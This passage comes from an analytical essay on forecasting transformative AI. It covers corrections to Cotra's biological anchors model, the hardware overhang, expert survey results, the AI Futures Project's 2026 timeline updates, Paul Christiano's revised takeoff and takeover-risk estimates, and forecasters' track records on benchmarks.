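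*Biological Anchors* collects several replies that accept part of this. Christiano compared Fritz, the computer chess champion of 1995, with a modern program. Modern algorithms would have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less computing power, while modern hardware made the same computing power far more than 1,000 times cheaper. By this measure, hardware contributed much more than software. But he conceded that old algorithms can't reach modern standards with any amount of hardware, so software matters more by that measure.

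Mark Xu, another participant, suggested why both can be true. Each algorithm improves with more computing power only within a certain range. New algorithms are often only slightly better at small scale, but they keep improving at scales where the old ones have stopped. This convincingly answers the Go example. It also means that a steady efficiency trend depends on people finding new algorithms before the existing ones stop improving.

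Yudkowsky's last argument was that forecasters always seem to put human-level AI about 30 years away. Moravec's first date and the date Kurzweil gave in 2001 were both 22 years ahead, and Cotra's was 32. Matthew Barnett tested this on a larger set of forecasts and found a median of 25 years when he left out dates after 2100. The pattern is a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust their assumptions until the date looks respectable. The pattern has since weakened, because the same kind of calculation now gives dates only a few years ahead.

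### Which inputs were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander found that Cotra's forecast was fairly accurate about spending and the price of computation, but far too low on algorithmic efficiency. She had assumed gains of about 30% a year, while Epoch's estimate was 200%, or a tripling each year.

Current prices support the first part. Cotra's trend implies that a dollar should buy 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP in late 2026. Even after this year's rise in rents, an H100 rented at $2.95 an hour and running at 40% of its rated speed delivers 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Her forecast of 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest training run of 2025 also looks reasonable, given that GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26.

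The efficiency figure came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a system that doesn't exist yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and that some readers would want to adjust it the other way. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

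The table shows when each anchor's median becomes affordable under different growth rates. It starts from Cotra's $1 billion in 2025 and leaves out her limits on prices, algorithms and spending, so its later dates are too early.

| Anchor | Cotra's rates | Efficiency triples every year | Compute also grows 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2027 | before 2025 | before 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2029 | 2028 |
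| Genome | 2040 | 2030 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2050 | 2036 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2060 | 2041 | 2037 |

Changing only the efficiency rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by 12 years. About five of those years come from Cotra assuming slower progress than the AlexNet study found, and the rest from the study itself being a poor guide. The last column uses the growth in real training compute that Alexander quotes from Epoch, a change that makes much less difference.

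The growth assumed in the last column can't continue for long. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, recent growth could continue until 2030, though a shortage of chips or energy, tighter regulation or a change in investor sentiment could end it sooner. By 2037, the training run in the bottom row would take about 30 times as much computation as all the world's AI chips could perform in a year, even if the stock doubles annually until 2030 and then grows 30% a year. Savings from better algorithms may also run out. In the medium-horizon case, Cotra assumed that they could reduce the computation needed by at most a factor of 1,000, a limit they would reach around now if the savings tripled each year.

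Alexander also reports a more careful correction by John Crox (2025), who put Epoch's data into Davidson's model. Davidson's original version had moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's version gives a median of 2030.

Alexander concludes that the approach was sound and that one bad input ruined the answer. That is too generous, because the corrected date can't be checked until AGI arrives. Many people now expect AGI around that date, but they could be wrong too. If transformative AI arrived in 2045, Cotra's original forecast would look more accurate than the corrected versions.

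The correction also tests only the half of the method that covers prices, spending and efficiency, which have little to do with biology and which anyone can compare with data. The biological half, how much computation the AI needs, is as uncertain as it was in 2020. Newer models have the same problem. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's model and *GATE* both took their training requirement from the same method.

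Some of Cotra's critics noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that her elaborate model depended on one or two inputs she had given little thought. He mainly criticized her assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, which has held up so far, but he also pointed to the efficiency figure. Marius Hobbhahn objected that she had used single values for efficiency and prices instead of ranges. Ranges would have made her forecast less precise and given more weight to early dates.

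If current opinion is correct, Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, but mostly not for the reason he gave. He expected a new kind of method to make the calculation obsolete, but progress has come mainly from scaling up and refining deep learning. Reasoning models are a partial exception because they rely on computation after training, which Cotra's model leaves out. Alexander considers this too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude, but reasoning models probably caused the 2024 speed-up. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute, so a forecast that counts only training now misses part of what drives progress.

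### The hardware overhang

Moravec thought hardware determines how fast AI advances. If ideas are the bottleneck instead, a hardware overhang could build up, meaning there is more computing power than AI developers know how to use. A Foresight Institute article on his forecasts describes the discovery of a "secret sauce" when the processing power to run a human mind is already cheap and plentiful. Such a discovery could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do.

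Suppose somebody found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a brain, and a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Then:

- Training would take 10^24 FLOP.
- A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of rated speed would finish in about seven hours.
- At $2.95 an hour for each chip, it would cost about $2 million.

At 10^17 FLOP/s for a brain, the run would still take only a month and cost about $200 million, which many companies could afford.

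In the central case, the new algorithm would need at least 100 times less computation than today's, because GPT-4.5 used over 100 human lifetimes' worth of computation and still fell short of human level. If efficiency normally triples each year, a hundredfold gain equals about four years of progress. If developers reached 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 and AI was still below human level, matching the brain's efficiency would reduce the computation needed by a factor of at least 200,000, equal to at least 11 years of progress.

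Chips that are already in use still count towards the overhang, because a company can move them to a better algorithm the same day. A common objection is that there is no surplus, since AI companies already use all the computing power they can buy. Rising rents and the shortage of chips in 2026 confirm that few are idle, but the overhang depends on how much more useful the chips could be.

The shortage of chips makes a sudden discovery less likely. When computing power is expensive, a company that finds a method twice as efficient saves billions of dollars, so thousands of researchers are looking for such methods. They are likely to find partial versions of a brain-like algorithm first and use each one immediately. Carl Shulman, a researcher who replied to Yudkowsky, adds that researchers tend to develop new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment with them. If so, hardware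 and algorithms advance together, leaving little time for a large gap to build up between them.

The record so far supports this gradual view. Efficiency has improved greatly since 2020, but no single step has been worth several years of progress. Reasoning models, the biggest change in method during that time, made the trend steeper but caused no large jump. Even in Christiano's chess example, where a program gets 20 years of better ideas at once, the compute needed falls only 50-fold.

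The main reason for doubt is Xu's point that new algorithms often show their full advantage only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, when training runs were small, so its advantage over older designs grew over several years as companies bought more chips. If a comparable idea appeared in 2027, those chips would already be installed, and developers could test it at full scale within months.

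## What experts and forecasters expect

Every forecast date based on computing power depends on a guess about how much computation AI needs. Surveys and forecasting panels collect such guesses directly. These guesses are weaker evidence than measurements because nobody has seen human-level AI arrive. Most of the people asked have also studied the same few trends, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond those trends.

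### Whether AI progress would explode

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated questions from 2016 and 2022 almost unchanged. In one of them, AI researchers judge an argument for an intelligence explosion. It holds that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The 2016 answers were widely spread:

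| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

The balance was similar in the later surveys. The question assumes that AI already does nearly all the research, so a high answer doesn't mean that someone expects an explosion soon. Another question in the 2016 survey relates more directly to takeoff speed. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them, and a 50% chance within 30 years. So researchers mostly thought a fast takeoff unlikely, but they answered before any AI could help much with research.

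In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance of a sharp acceleration in AI progress. METR wrote at the time that, if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers at months-long projects in under a decade. The latest trend is much faster. If the 50% time horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 500 hours, or about three months of work, in a little over a year. Forecasts made under the older assumption may therefore be too low. The study was also a pilot, which is mainly a way to test the questions.

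The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a larger panel called LEAP, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030, according to the corrected account in FRI's *Introducing LEAP*. FRI had first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain of moderate progress and expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it.

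A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), objects that even the panel's "slow" scenario describes AI close to human level by 2030. Anyone who expected slower progress had no suitable option, so the answers are a poor guide to how fast the experts expect AI to improve.

### When AI will match people

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI Impacts' newest survey, which covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. But the researchers answered in October 2023, before the first reasoning models were released.

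The same survey gave 2116 as the median date for machines being able to do every occupation. This is hard to reconcile with the 2047 date for every task, because an occupation consists of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the time the economy needs to adopt AI, but AI Impacts had told respondents to consider only feasibility, not adoption. They also report that different wordings of the same question can move the date by 10 to 15 years. Many respondents probably had no settled view, so the exact years are unreliable.

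The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

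If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. Combining the experts' answers on whether and when it will happen gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance by the late 2050s. This is a rough calculation, since the two median answers may come from different experts.

Both definitions are demanding. AI could do most office work, or nearly all AI research, and still not meet FRI's definition because of one difficult profession. AI Impacts' definition also includes physical tasks. A takeoff driven by automated AI research could therefore begin well before either date, even if the forecasts are right.

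### The AI Futures Project's change of dates

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, now updates its forecasts regularly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) moved the project's dates only slightly earlier.

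The project's main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His colleague Eli Lifland's median estimate was about 2030, according to the blogger Zvi.

Five days after METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That would be a very rapid takeoff, with at most about a year between the two milestones.

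They reached their dates for the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which ideas to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research gained from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
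| Davidson's simple model, assuming that software improvements alone cause a runaway | 2027 |
| The project's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use data about one company, so the agreement between their dates is less impressive than it looks. The last method also depends on METR's estimate being right. Lifland and colleagues read the report as showing that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, but even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned that speedup less than a 4% chance by November. Keeping only the runs that match it therefore discards more than 96% of the model's runs.

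That would be reasonable if METR's measurement were exact. Suppose instead that METR would report such a speed-up 60% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. Someone who had given the speed-up a 4% chance should then raise that to 14%. The 60% and 15% are invented, but they show how much the result depends on measurement error. Lifland and colleagues reasonably reply that their model may have put the chance of the speed-up too low. They looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

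Another reason for caution is that OpenAI found only a small increase in its pace on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks anybody surprised by METR's report should have changed their predicted dates months earlier.

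### Christiano's change of view

Paul Christiano's new forecast attracted particular attention because he had been the best-known advocate of gradual progress. In his November 2026 lectures, reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years. By takeover, he meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth and people would be unable to stop them. He stressed that no quantitative model or set of similar past cases supports a particular probability.

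In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He said the most obvious way he had been wrong was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated".

METR's report and AI's recent performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science had changed his mind. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but AI companies are also investing far more in automating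 it. The comparison is weakest for research that a computer can't check, which is where METR found AI least useful.

Christiano still describes AI gradually taking over AI research and adding more and better labour, rather than a sudden jump, but he now thinks this could take only months. Under his 2018 definition, that would probably be a fast takeoff, since it would leave no time for a four-year doubling of world output first. He gives superintelligence that soon only a one-in-three chance.

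His estimate of the danger has risen too. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, or about 5% a year, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). By November he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

These changes of mind are not independent, so their agreement adds only a little to the evidence in METR's report. That report was the largest single influence on Lifland and colleagues and one of Christiano's two main reasons. Cotra, who has also warned of a possible intelligence explosion, works at METR and is married to Christiano, as Mother Jones notes.

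### Why others expect decades

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most forecasts in the early rounds of the panel (LEAP) fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed substantially with one another, which accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

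Much of the disagreement is about whether better benchmark scores will lead to automated research or large effects on society. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. The two can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about their effects. Critics quoted by Mother Jones add that recent progress required huge increases in money and computing power, and that these increases may not continue.

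Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, gives an intermediate forecast, with a 25% chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He says self-improvement could make it arrive sooner, but AI might improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from, or be unable to keep learning on the job. He also expects computing power to become harder to expand around 2028, which would matter more if better algorithms depend on computing power. These are good reasons to allow for later dates, though none implies a particular decade.

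### How forecasters have done

Panels have often underestimated progress on benchmarks:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | Median expert 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
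| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The olympiad forecasts come from Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The programming forecast dates from late 2025, when experts didn't expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss was smaller than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems. The experts in effect predicted two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five.

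The error on time horizons is harder to dismiss. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart three days before FRI's survey closed, and the model nearly reached the level that experts expected by December. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If the horizon doubles every four months from 3.1 hours in April, it will reach eight hours in autumn 2026.

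Other forecasters did better. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast was close on most benchmarks, though about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the group underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much public attention AI would get. These forecasters had a median of 2030 for AI better than people at every cognitive task. Their accuracy about 2025 gives little reason to trust that date, because Epoch AI found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results no better than those who expected it later.

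Bold forecasts have also predicted faster progress than occurred, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that *AI 2027* did so. Ryan Greenblatt, an expert who follows the field closely, had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible. When it didn't happen, he lowered his odds of fully automated AI research before 2028 in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). METR's estimate for 2026 was then above the range he had expected, so he apparently underestimated the speed of progress after overestimating it the year before.

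This record is a strong reason to expect benchmark results sooner than panels predict, but a weaker reason to move their AGI dates earlier, because those dates also depend on doubts that benchmarks can't settle. How panels revise their forecasts is more useful evidence. Forecasters who used all the available information wouldn't keep revising in the same direction, yet AI Impacts' median moved 13 years earlier in one year. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, FRI's experts also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040, though only by 0.2 on a ten-level scale. They are probably still reacting too slowly, and it would be reasonable to move FRI's 2050 date about a decade earlier.

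The same record gives little support to the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast. Lifland's median moved three years within three months, mostly because of one heavily redacted report, and a second report with different results could move it back.
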